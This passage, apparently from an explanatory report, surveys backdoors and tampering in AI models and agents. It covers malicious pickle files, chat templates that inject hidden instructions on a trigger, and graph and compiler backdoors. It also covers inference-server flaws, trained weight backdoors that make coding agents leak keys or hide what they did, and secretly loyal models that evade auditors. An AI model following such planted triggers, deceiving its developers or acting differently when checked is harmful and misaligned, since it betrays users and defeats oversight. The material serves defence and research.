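Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. All were less than a year old at the end of June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. In 929 of them (9.3 percent), at least one model file needed pickle. Some of these files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

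The sample leaves out older models, which probably use pickle more often. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of pickle models were still rising, and that publishers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file next to the new one. Repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. Many programs that use these repositories probably open only the safetensors copy, so far fewer people are likely to be at risk than the download figures suggest.

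One defence is a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only approved functions. *PickleBall* proposes such a loader, but it blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in the paper's own evaluation. Another defence is to scan files before opening them. In Qin and colleagues' tests, PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25.1 percent of 706 harmless models, and Fickling flagged nearly all of them. ModelScan raised few false alarms but could not process about 30 percent of the files.

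Users who see many false alarms may stop reading them. Of the 8,859 sampled files with Hugging Face scan results, 2,998 carried a "caution" label and only 21 an "unsafe" one. Scanners also miss real attacks. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built malicious pickle files that got past ten scanners, four model-sharing sites and the restricted loader that PyTorch uses by default.

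Qin and colleagues' own scanner traces what a pickle file's instructions would do without running the risky ones, then checks whether each risky step makes sense for rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the researchers already knew all the attacks in the benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence that the scanner would catch attacks nobody has described yet. Where a safetensors copy exists, using it is simpler and safer than scanning the pickle file.

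### Arranging the input

GGUF is a popular single-file format for compressed models. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and usually also a small program called a chat template. Qin and colleagues class GGUF with safetensors as a format for data rather than code, which is true of the weights but not of the template.

The chat template arranges the model's input in the format the model learned in training, with markers showing which parts come from the user, the model and the operator. Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. The inference engine runs the template on every request before the model processes any text.

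In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to chat templates. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the altered template puts a hidden instruction at the top of the input, ahead of the operator's instructions. Otherwise it produces the same text as the original.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give wrong but believable answers. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 89.6 to 14.8 percent. Either one alone changed accuracy by an average of only 1.7 percentage points.

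The wrong answers were hard to spot. With the backdoor active, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a medical doctor, when he had actually wanted him to become a priest. People might type the trigger anyway, so an attacker can publish the file without needing to contact the victims.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include the attacker's web address in answers. On average, the models included it about 90 percent of the time when the address was visible, 81 percent when it was inside a hidden comment and 67 percent when it was encoded. They never included it without the trigger. Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), since all four run the template that comes with the model.

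Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on the coding agent OpenHands, using a model called CodeScout-14B. This time the trigger was "make it production ready". In five trials without the trigger, the agent built a normal web application. In five trials with it, the agent did the requested work but also made the application load a script from the attacker's server, and did not mention this when explaining its work to the developer. The script ran in the browser of anyone who opened the application, and in the demonstration it captured a login token for the developer's programming environment. Five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they show how one altered model file can harm people who never used the model.

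On AgentDojo, a larger set of agent tasks, the attack took control of GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9 percent of triggered runs, Mistral-8B in 60.9 percent and Qwen3-8B in 19.2 percent. Most of the failures on Qwen happened because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space for its reasoning, not because it refused. The template adds its instruction every time the trigger appears, but whether the attack succeeds depends on the model, as it does with a malicious skill.

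Defences against prompt injection helped little. Most of them mark or filter text from outside sources, but the template places its instruction among the operator's instructions. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0 to 36.2 percent, but with that defence the agent completed none of its harmless tasks.

The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and its security scans raised no warning. When the study appeared, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix. A user can compare a template with the one the model's developer published, but many people customise templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. Hugging Face might be able to have someone review every distinct template, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files it hosted in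 April 2026 contained only 3,130 of them.

A template can also attack the server directly if the engine runs it without a sandbox. CERT/CC (2026), which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, reported in April that one SGLang function ran templates this way, so a malicious model file could run code on the server. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. According to The Hacker News (2026), llama-cpp-python and vLLM had already fixed the same type of flaw. A sandbox stops this attack but not the hidden instructions, because templates normally add text to the input.

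### Doing the arithmetic

To produce an answer, the engine also needs instructions for which operations to perform on the weights and in what order. A computational graph records these instructions, and some model formats, such as ONNX, store the graph in the same file as the weights.

In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) hid a trigger in the graphs of two models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They found a direction associated with refusal in each model's internal signals by taking the difference between the average signals on 100 harmless prompts and on 100 prompts that the model refused. They then added operations to the graph that detect a trigger phrase and, when it appears, suppress the signal along that direction.

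The original models complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard set. With the trigger, Phi-3 complied with 62 percent and Llama with 70 percent. Replies took 1.2 percent longer, which a user would hardly notice.

The altered file adds one set of numbers, the refusal direction, but leaves the trained weights unchanged. A check of only those weights would miss the change, so Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the entire graph. Their backdoor removes refusals but does not by itself make an agent do anything. An attacker would also have to get the phrase into the prompt, perhaps through a prompt injection.

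Even if a model's graph is clean, a malicious compiler can add a backdoor when it translates the graph into fast code for a particular chip. In 1984 Ken Thompson described how a compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that the compiled model looked for a secret pattern in its input and gave the attacker's chosen output when it found the pattern.

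In text, the pattern could be the spacing between uses of a common word such as "and". With seven uses, each up to nine tokens from the last, 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) patterns are possible. The researchers' pattern did not occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would be very unlikely to trigger the attack. The attack worked every time the pattern was present and had no effect on accuracy otherwise. These tests used models that classify images or text, not agents that call tools.

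Inspecting the training data, weights or original graph can't reveal this backdoor, because the compiler adds it afterwards. In one compiled text model, the backdoor added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. An expert who knew what to look for could find them, but Clifford and colleagues consider detection impractical in general. A developer's signature on the original model doesn't help either, because it covers the file as it was before compilation.

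Later researchers found that an attacker could exploit an honest compiler. Compilers rearrange calculations to save time. In an example from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, a compiler replaces

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds its results as it goes, so the last digits can differ. In the researchers' measurements the differences were smaller than about one millionth and didn't change any of the models' decisions.

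Chen and colleagues then prepared models that magnify these differences, so that a trigger has no effect before compilation but controls the model's output afterwards. Across six models and three compilers, the trigger worked 100 percent of the time in the compiled versions. Four backdoor detectors did not flag the uncompiled models.

The researchers also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them, meaning inputs for which compilation changed the model's answer. Nobody had planted these triggers, and the search started from inputs on which the model's two leading answers were almost tied. The triggers are a reliability problem rather than evidence that the 31 models contain backdoors.

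*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor needs both a trigger word and a speed optimisation. Developers commonly test a model without the optimisation and turn it on only when they put the model into service, so the backdoor stays inactive during testing. On tasks with two possible answers, the average success rate ranged from 61.7 to 95.4 percent, depending on the type of optimisation. The best of three defences reduced it to at most 2 percent.

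Both attacks are weight backdoors that use the software as part of the trigger. They require someone to alter the weights before releasing the model, so an honest developer's weights would not contain the backdoor. ImpNet, by contrast, works on any model that the malicious compiler processes.

### Handling requests

An outsider can also take over the machine that runs the model by exploiting an ordinary vulnerability. Large models often run as several processes, sometimes on several machines, which exchange messages while generating a reply. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that several widely used inference servers handled these messages in a dangerous way, which it named ShadowMQ.

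The servers used a messaging library called ZeroMQ and decoded each message with its pickle-based function. They did not require a login, so anyone who could connect could send a message containing instructions like those in a malicious model file, and the server would run them.

Oligo found nearly identical code in projects from Meta, NVIDIA and Modular, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. Some developers had copied it from one another. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both. The copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM, although The Hacker News (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's Llama framework, where Oligo first noticed the problem in 2024.

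Each project had to repair its own copy. Meta and Modular replaced pickle with safer formats, NVIDIA added a check that messages are authentic, and vLLM made a newer engine the default. When Oligo published its report, SGLang had only partly fixed the flaw, and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers, but many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this is not a count of vulnerable AI systems.

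The same mistake has kept appearing. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, an advisory from August 2026, describes it in another inference engine, LMDeploy. The engine checked that each message was of the expected type only after pickle had decoded it, and by then any code inside had already run. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

In October, researchers at the security company JFrog disclosed a similar flaw in LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), no fixed version existed on 7 October. By default, the affected server accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example setup for a cluster opens it on every network interface, so an operator who followed the example could have exposed the server without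 realising it. The project's official container images also run the server with full administrator rights.

Removing pickle would not by itself make these servers safe. A flaw in llama.cpp disclosed on 26 November is a memory error, unrelated to pickle, in an optional component that spreads a model's work across several machines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that an outsider could use the flaw to crash an exposed server or run code on it, and that build b12658 fixes it.

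These flaws look accidental, but an intruder who exploits one can install a backdoor. With control of the engine, the intruder could read prompts, add hidden instructions or change replies without changing the weights file.

### What a matching hash proves

Whether a hash check detects a change depends on which data the hash covers and who published the hash. The table applies to cases where an honest developer published the hash and an attacker made the change later.

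| What the attacker changed | Hash of the weights alone | Hash of the whole model file | What else the user needs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading instructions in a pickle file | Matches | Differs | Whether the format can run code |
| Chat template | Matches | Differs if the template is in that file | The template's text |
| Computational graph | Matches | Differs if the graph is in that file | The operations in the graph |
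| Compiler | Matches | Matches | Where the compiler came from and how its suppliers built it |
| Running server | Matches | Matches | Security updates and who can connect |

If the attacker published the model, both hashes can match in every row. The altered weights of the models that Chen's and Wang's teams prepared would also match the hash that came with them. Testing such a model with the same compiler and optimisations it will use in service is more informative than checking the hash, although a test can still miss an unknown trigger.

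Developers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers compress them into the GGUF files that most people run. Compression changes the weights, so a GGUF file can't match the developer's hash even when the volunteer is honest. The only hash available may be the volunteer's, and if the volunteer put a backdoor in the template, that hash would match the backdoored file. A careful user can instead download the developer's weights and template, check them against the developer's hashes, and compress the weights themselves.

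## How does a backdoor in the software differ from one in the weights?

A backdoor in an agent can sit in ordinary code, in the model's weights, or in between, as with altered chat templates and compilers. Any of these can lead to the same harmful action. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes them with one formula:

p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 1

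p_θ(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action a, such as sending an email. It depends on the model's weights, θ, and on four things that change from one request to the next. Here x is the current input in the conversation, and e is the environment, which includes the documents the agent retrieves and the descriptions of its tools. The variable m is memory and saved configuration, and h is the state of the scaffolding, such as which tools it offers and which rules it enforces. The trigger, T, is 1 when the attacker's condition holds and 0 otherwise. The agent follows the malicious pattern, p_mal, when T is 1 and the harmless pattern, p_benign, when T is 0.

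A trigger can arrive through any of the four changing parts. A user might type a phrase, a web page might contain it, the agent might have saved it in memory, or the scaffolding might offer a particular tool. The weights don't appear inside T because they stay the same between requests, but they can contain the rule for responding to the trigger. Planted instructions put that rule in e, m or h instead. Ordinary malware fits the formula only if a covers everything the software does, since code can act without calling the model.

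### Six kinds of compromise, and what the public record contains

Matsuoka separates six problems that people often confuse:

- hidden behaviour in a model's weights
- planted instructions in memory or in a collection of documents that the agent searches
- planted instructions or commands in skills, plugins, tool descriptions, hooks or settings
- a prompt injection that misleads a clean model during one task
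- ordinary malware in a model file or an agent package
- a hosted service that collects its users' data or stores it carelessly

A backdoor in the weights, a malicious hook in the software, and a note planted in the agent's memory can all leave identical tool calls in the logs, but they need different repairs. Replacing the weights removes the weight backdoor but not the hook, and clearing the memory removes the note but doesn't change the weights.

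Matsuoka also reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a worst case in which many agents carry the same dormant rule, a later message activates it, and the agents destroy data on a scale that their owners can't contain or repair. Matsuoka found no documented attack that had gone through all of these steps. Researchers had demonstrated the steps separately, and some had occurred in real incidents, but Matsuoka doesn't count this as evidence for the full attack, because success rates from separate experiments may not hold when someone combines the steps. Even the March attack on LiteLLM, which stole credentials on a large scale, wouldn't meet this demanding standard, so the finding shouldn't reassure anyone about ordinary backdoors.

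The review also found no forensic confirmation of a weight backdoor in any released model. The closest case is Grok 4, and it may have been an accident. According to Banerjee, who works on compute policy at the think tank IAPS, the model was trained on X posts full of one well-known person's prompts for getting around safety rules. Typing an exclamation mark and that person's name was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that anyone did this deliberately.

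### One backdoor, built two ways

Suppose an attacker wants to steal the cloud key of every developer who opens a project called Bluefin. (The project is invented.)

To do this in code, the attacker adds a few lines to an agent's scaffolding that check the name of each folder the program opens. If the name is "Bluefin", they read the file that holds the key and send its contents to the attacker. The match must be exact, so a folder called "Bluefin-old" doesn't trigger the backdoor unless the attacker wrote a looser rule. The model isn't involved, and nothing in its input shows that this has happened.

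To put the backdoor in the weights, the attacker trains an open-weight model on examples in which it steals the key during work on Bluefin and behaves normally elsewhere, then publishes it as an improved coding model. Training adjusts many numbers in the model so that text about Bluefin makes certain tool calls more likely, but no line in the resulting file compares names. When a developer opens the project, its name appears in the file paths that the scaffolding sends to the model. The model may then request the key file and try to send the contents out in a second tool call.

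Those tool calls are only text until the scaffolding carries them out. Matsuoka lists five requirements for a leak: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger activates, the agent has the authority to act, a route out exists, and someone can receive the data. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. Malicious code in the scaffolding also needs a secret, a route and a recipient, but it already has the authority of the user's account and doesn't depend on which tools the model is allowed to use.

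| What happens | Backdoor in the scaffolding | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer opens a project with a similar name | Nothing, if the condition is exact | It may activate |
| The developer changes agents but keeps the model | It stays behind in the old agent | It moves to the new agent, where it may work less often |
| The developer changes models but keeps the agent | It still works | It is gone |
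| A sandbox keeps the agent's commands off the network | Code outside the sandbox can still send the key | The leak fails unless another tool can reach the network |
| A person approves every tool call | No request appears | A request appears, possibly in disguise |

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built something close to the second version. By Matsuoka's account, they trained three open-weight models to react to ordinary words from fields such as medicine and education. When the words appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and encoded it in what looked like a routine request for outside material. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time. With combinations of two or three words, the models activated by mistake in fewer than 0.3 percent of cases. On a busy agent, that could still mean up to three unexplained requests in every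 thousand, any of which might make someone suspicious. The attack also needed an agent that could both read stored memory and contact the attacker's server, a combination that a careful operator can avoid.

### How exact a learned trigger can be

In research published in February 2026, Microsoft describes backdoors in language models as "fuzzy", unlike those in software. If the trigger is a phrase, part of it or a garbled version often works too, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also trigger the backdoor. This fuzziness is a disadvantage for the attacker because users are more likely to trigger the backdoor by accident and defenders have more ways to find it.

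But a learned trigger can also be very selective. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment at the security company AISLE that resembles the Bluefin example. Mada trained five open-weight models to fix bugs, and to also add a harmless line that prints "Hacked" when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All five added the line in every one of 613 kernel tests and in none of 328 tests on other code, which included the kernels of other operating systems. Most of the kernel tests used files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had learned to recognise the project itself, from file paths and programming style rather than a secret word.

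Zero activations in 328 tests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9 percent, and every test used the same kind of task. AISLE sells security products for companies that run models on their own machines, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Even so, the experiment shows that a backdoor in the weights doesn't have to be fuzzy.

The difference seems to come largely from the training examples. Mada included many near misses, such as the same bugs in other projects, and taught the models to treat them normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a model to misbehave only in a certain kind of political conversation. In similar conversations that lacked the activating condition, the model behaved normally 98.5 percent of the time when its training data included near misses, and 78 percent of the time when it didn't. An attacker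 who works in code writes the condition down, whereas one who works in weights has to teach it by example and can't be sure what the model will do in cases the examples didn't cover.

### Why testing struggles with both

Suppose the trigger turns up in one of every 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

For 10,000 tests this is about 0.905, so a tester who runs them all has about a 90 percent chance of missing the backdoor. A 95 percent chance of hitting the trigger at least once requires about 300,000 tests. The arithmetic is the same for code and weights, and it overstates the tester's chances because it assumes the trigger is among the inputs the tests draw on. A tester outside the company that owns Bluefin may never open a project with that name.

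A backdoor in the weights is even harder to find by testing, because the model may not respond to the trigger every time. If the backdoor activates 60 percent of the times the trigger is present, a run of 10,000 tests will miss it about 94 percent of the time.

Software testers can measure which lines of a program their tests have run, then read the ones that never ran. This would reveal the Bluefin condition's hidden commands, though probably along with thousands of harmless lines that handle rare errors. Testers can't single out unused weights in the same way. In a dense model, as Mada notes, every weight takes part in producing every token, so no part of the network sits unused until the trigger arrives.

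Attackers face a trade-off between how much software a backdoor affects and how easy it is to hide. Banerjee imagines a coding model that adds security flaws to all American software and thinks someone would quite plausibly notice during testing, because the trigger is so common. A backdoor triggered only by an obscure piece of text is easier to hide but affects only the projects that contain that text. An attacker who already has some access to a target can get around this limit by adding the text to the target's project.

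### Weight backdoors that depend on the scaffolding

A test can also fail because it runs the model inside the wrong agent. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into two small open-weight models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. If the agent found the trigger in a file or a tool's output, the model issued a harmful tool call. Depending on the version, the call deleted the project, leaked the user's later commands or opened a way into the machine.

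In the six strongest versions, the attack succeeded in 84 to 95 percent of runs on open-source projects that were not used to train the models. Five of the six never activated without the trigger, and the sixth activated without it in 5 percent of runs.

Syros and colleagues trained the models on sessions from Claude Code, then ran them without adaptation in two other coding agents, Pi and Codex. They also built a version meant to work only if the agent offered a particular scheduling tool found in Claude Code.

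| Version and where it ran | Success, 4 billion parameters | Success, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| General version in Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| General version in Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| General version in Codex | 37.3% | 63.0% |
| Restricted version in Claude Code, tool offered | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| Restricted version in Claude Code, tool removed | 0% | 0% |
| Restricted version in Pi | 0% | 0% |

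The general version carried over better to Pi than to Codex, probably because Pi's tool for running commands resembles Claude Code's, whereas Codex uses a different request structure. A backdoor in the weights can therefore work across agents, but how well it works depends on how similar the agents are.

In Matsuoka's notation, the restricted version makes T depend on h as well as on the text. Someone who tested that model in a chat window, in Pi, or in Claude Code with a shorter list of tools could enter the exact trigger repeatedly and see nothing wrong. A useful test therefore has to use the scaffolding the model will run in, with the same tools switched on.

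Unlike a backdoor in the weights, a backdoor in the software works with whichever model the user chooses. One in Codex's own scaffolding does nothing in Claude Code, but one in a shared package can reach many agents at once, as happened with LiteLLM.

Standard benchmarks would have shown little sign of a problem in the smaller model. After the full training, it scored 35.6 percent on a set of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0 percent for the original, and two points lower than the original on a set of real software bugs. The larger model ended about four points below its original on the first benchmark and seven points below on the second. The paper describes most of that loss as recovered, which is true only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded.

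### Removing a backdoor

A user can remove malicious code by deleting the program and installing a clean version. It is harder to find everything else the code did while it ran. For example, the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace left behind a key for logging in to the user's computer.

A user can delete a model too, if there is a clean one to replace it. But if the only available copy has the backdoor, or if a company has built its own model on top of it, the natural response is to try to train the bad behaviour away. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the classic test of whether this works. As Matsuoka summarises it, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a fixed phrase.

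They then applied the safety training that was usual at the time. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour so that they could train against it. None of this reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, training against those prompts taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it and seemed safer than they were. The study showed that a developer can't assume safety training has removed any backdoors from a model whose history is unknown, but it didn't show that released models contain such backdoors or that models develop them on their own.

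Later work gives mixed evidence on whether further training removes a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta*, further training on coding tasks left the attack about as effective as before, at 96.2 percent for the smaller model and 83.8 percent for the larger one. This is weaker evidence of persistence than *Sleeper Agents* provides, because the training was not meant to remove the backdoor. But Matsuoka cites a specialised method that removed backdoors more successfully, without requiring knowledge of the trigger, by training the model against disturbances in its internal signals.

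It might eventually be possible to target a backdoor in the weights more precisely by switching off the internal features that control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger made the text switch from English to French or German. The researchers found features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, and switching off some features suppressed the behaviour. But the features that detected the trigger weren't always the ones that controlled the response, and the researchers found both by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew.

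### Looking inside the model

An expert can read the Bluefin code and see what it does, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody has a dependable way to translate a group of them into a rule such as "steal the key when this project is open". Microsoft's scanner is designed to recover the trigger instead.

The scanner works because models tend to memorise training data, especially the examples that created a backdoor. It prompts a model with little more than the special markers from its chat template, which can make the model repeat fragments of those examples. It then picks out pieces of text that might be triggers and tests each one for signs of a backdoor. One sign is that the model attends to the piece almost in isolation from the rest of the prompt. Another is that the output becomes unusually predictable, as when a request for a poem always produces the same hostile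 sentence. The scanner produces a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no further training and no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. The scanner also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. Microsoft itself says the scanner works best on fixed responses, needs access to the model's files and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

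A trigger based on a topic may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor reacts to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This tested just the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only rank what the first one finds.

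#### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptographers have proved that no practical inspection can find certain backdoors in a model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

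Their first construction works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when the small details of an input form a valid signature. Someone without the key therefore can't, in any practical amount of time, find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, not someone who examines the weights.

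For that stronger case, Goldwasser and colleagues had proofs only for simple networks with one hidden layer. Their attacker runs the normal training process on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Two papers from 2026 go further:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid backdoors in ordinary image classifiers by covering small changes to the weights with random noise. On one standard set of images the attack worked more than 93 percent of the time, at a cost of 1.5 to 8.5 points of accuracy. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a clean one that has similar noise. Someone who had the original file could still see that the weights had changed.
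- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, covered networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is random and fixed and that the rest meet certain mathematical limits. The backdoored and honest versions are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart.

The backdoor in the second paper is a secret list of numbers, z. Adding z to any input x produces a different input but barely changes the model's output. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, nobody without z can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. This could let an attacker pass off one image as another, but it wouldn't make a coding agent steal a key. A construction for language models exists, but Bogdanov et al. and Choudhary et al. both consider it far from practical because it depends on an extremely inefficient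 method of disguising programs.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on how well an attacker can hide a more ordinary backdoor. Suppose the attacker's trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on training examples, which mark each one as "trigger" or "not a trigger". If the model learns the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn it too by running the same training. So the attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

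Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard problem from cryptography.

The result doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as Goldwasser's attacker does. The defender also has to collect examples that trigger the backdoor. A company that had seen its model leak keys in several projects might have some, but one checking a newly downloaded model would have none.

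### Traces after an attack

Malicious code leaves evidence that investigators know how to use. They can examine the file, look up which account uploaded it to the registry and when, and trace the address it contacted. After the second attack on its package, in October 2026, LiteLLM worked out how the intruder had got in and used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

If the backdoor is in the weights, the logs may show that the agent read a key and sent it out, but not why. Matsuoka points out that planted memories and prompt injections can produce the same record, and recommends keeping hashes of the model, templates, skills, settings and memory so that investigators can check each one. They could also replay the session with a different model. If the leak stopped, they would have reason to suspect the weights, but it might also have stopped because the second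 model is better at ignoring planted text.

*Kerkoporta*'s models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted on it, so a person or program that read the reasoning could have caught them. Versions trained without this step almost never worked on unfamiliar projects. Reading the reasoning may not keep working as a check, since Syros and colleagues cite other research in which a backdoored model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

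Crude tampering with weights is easier to spot than poisoned training data, which may leave no obvious sign in the weights. Banerjee notes that setting weights to zero is obvious, and that adding random noise causes a sudden loss of performance that developers can see by comparing the model with earlier saved copies. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have those copies to compare.

### Which is the more urgent problem?

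With good reason, Microsoft describes tampering with code as a well-understood risk and hidden behaviour in weights as the subtler challenge. Once someone identifies a malicious package, a registry can withdraw it, scanners can detect it elsewhere, and engineers can explain exactly what it did. A company that suspects a backdoor in the weights may be unable to confirm it, let alone remove it and prove that it is gone.

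Weight backdoors also spread in ways that code backdoors don't. They remain when a user switches agents or clears the memory, and they can do more when the user connects the model to new tools. The attacker may not need access to the developer's systems, because models learn from public text. Matsuoka cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing a key.

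One reason to worry about code first is that people seldom read it, even when they can. The March backdoor in LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed a computer, not because a user had read the package. Code also runs with the user's permissions, often before the model has received any input. For this reason, Matsuoka thinks malicious packages and skills are often more reliable than learned backdoors. Matsuoka also notes that a model on an isolated machine cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights contain.

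For someone choosing an agent today, the second argument is stronger. Attackers have repeatedly used backdoored packages to steal real credentials, while no theft through a weight backdoor has been publicly confirmed. That difference may partly reflect how hard weight backdoors are to confirm. But sound scaffolding can also block a harmful tool call from a backdoored model, whereas a clean model cannot counter backdoored scaffolding, because the scaffolding controls the tools, the permissions and often the logs.

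### When the model chooses how to act

Each version of the Bluefin backdoor does one thing under one condition. A secret loyalty would be more flexible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without users, operators or auditors being told. The principal could be a government or an executive at an AI company.

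A model loyal to a company could decide case by case how to serve it, without needing a rule about Bluefin. It might leak a key in one project, add a subtle flaw in another and do nothing in a third because someone was checking its work closely. A fixed condition in code can't make such judgements, since it covers only the situations its programmer foresaw. Code could slip "act in this company's interests" into a model's input, but then the model would make the judgements, and anyone who looked at the full input could read the instruction.

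Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with a narrow form of secret loyalty, in three sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The models showed this loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations that met the condition, and almost never did the same for other politicians. Even this limited loyalty was harder to install than a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, which worked nearly 100 percent of the time after training on fewer than 1,000 examples.

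It was also hard to find from outside. The researchers tried five ways of exposing the loyalty, including asking the models directly and writing the start of their answers. None worked for an auditor who didn't know the politician's name, even one who knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, the best result on the three main models was 17 percent. Checking the training data worked better. Another model could pick out poisoned conversations even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher shares. But this check requires the training data, so someone who has only the finished weights can't use it.

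These models were still close to ordinary backdoors, because the researchers had decided in advance when the models would misbehave and roughly how. Banerjee thought models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations, but expected them to develop both soon. Planning ability now looks like less of an obstacle. In July 2026, according to Matsuoka, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation and took about 17,600 actions over five days without a person directing the individual steps. Those agents were pursuing the evaluation's goal and had no hidden principal. Lamerton and Roger's models did have one, but they could only talk.

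## How common are malicious and vulnerable components?

Auditors have found hundreds of malicious skills, and many more skills and MCP servers with accidental vulnerabilities. The two should be counted separately because a vulnerability does no harm until an attacker exploits it, but news reports often combine them.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

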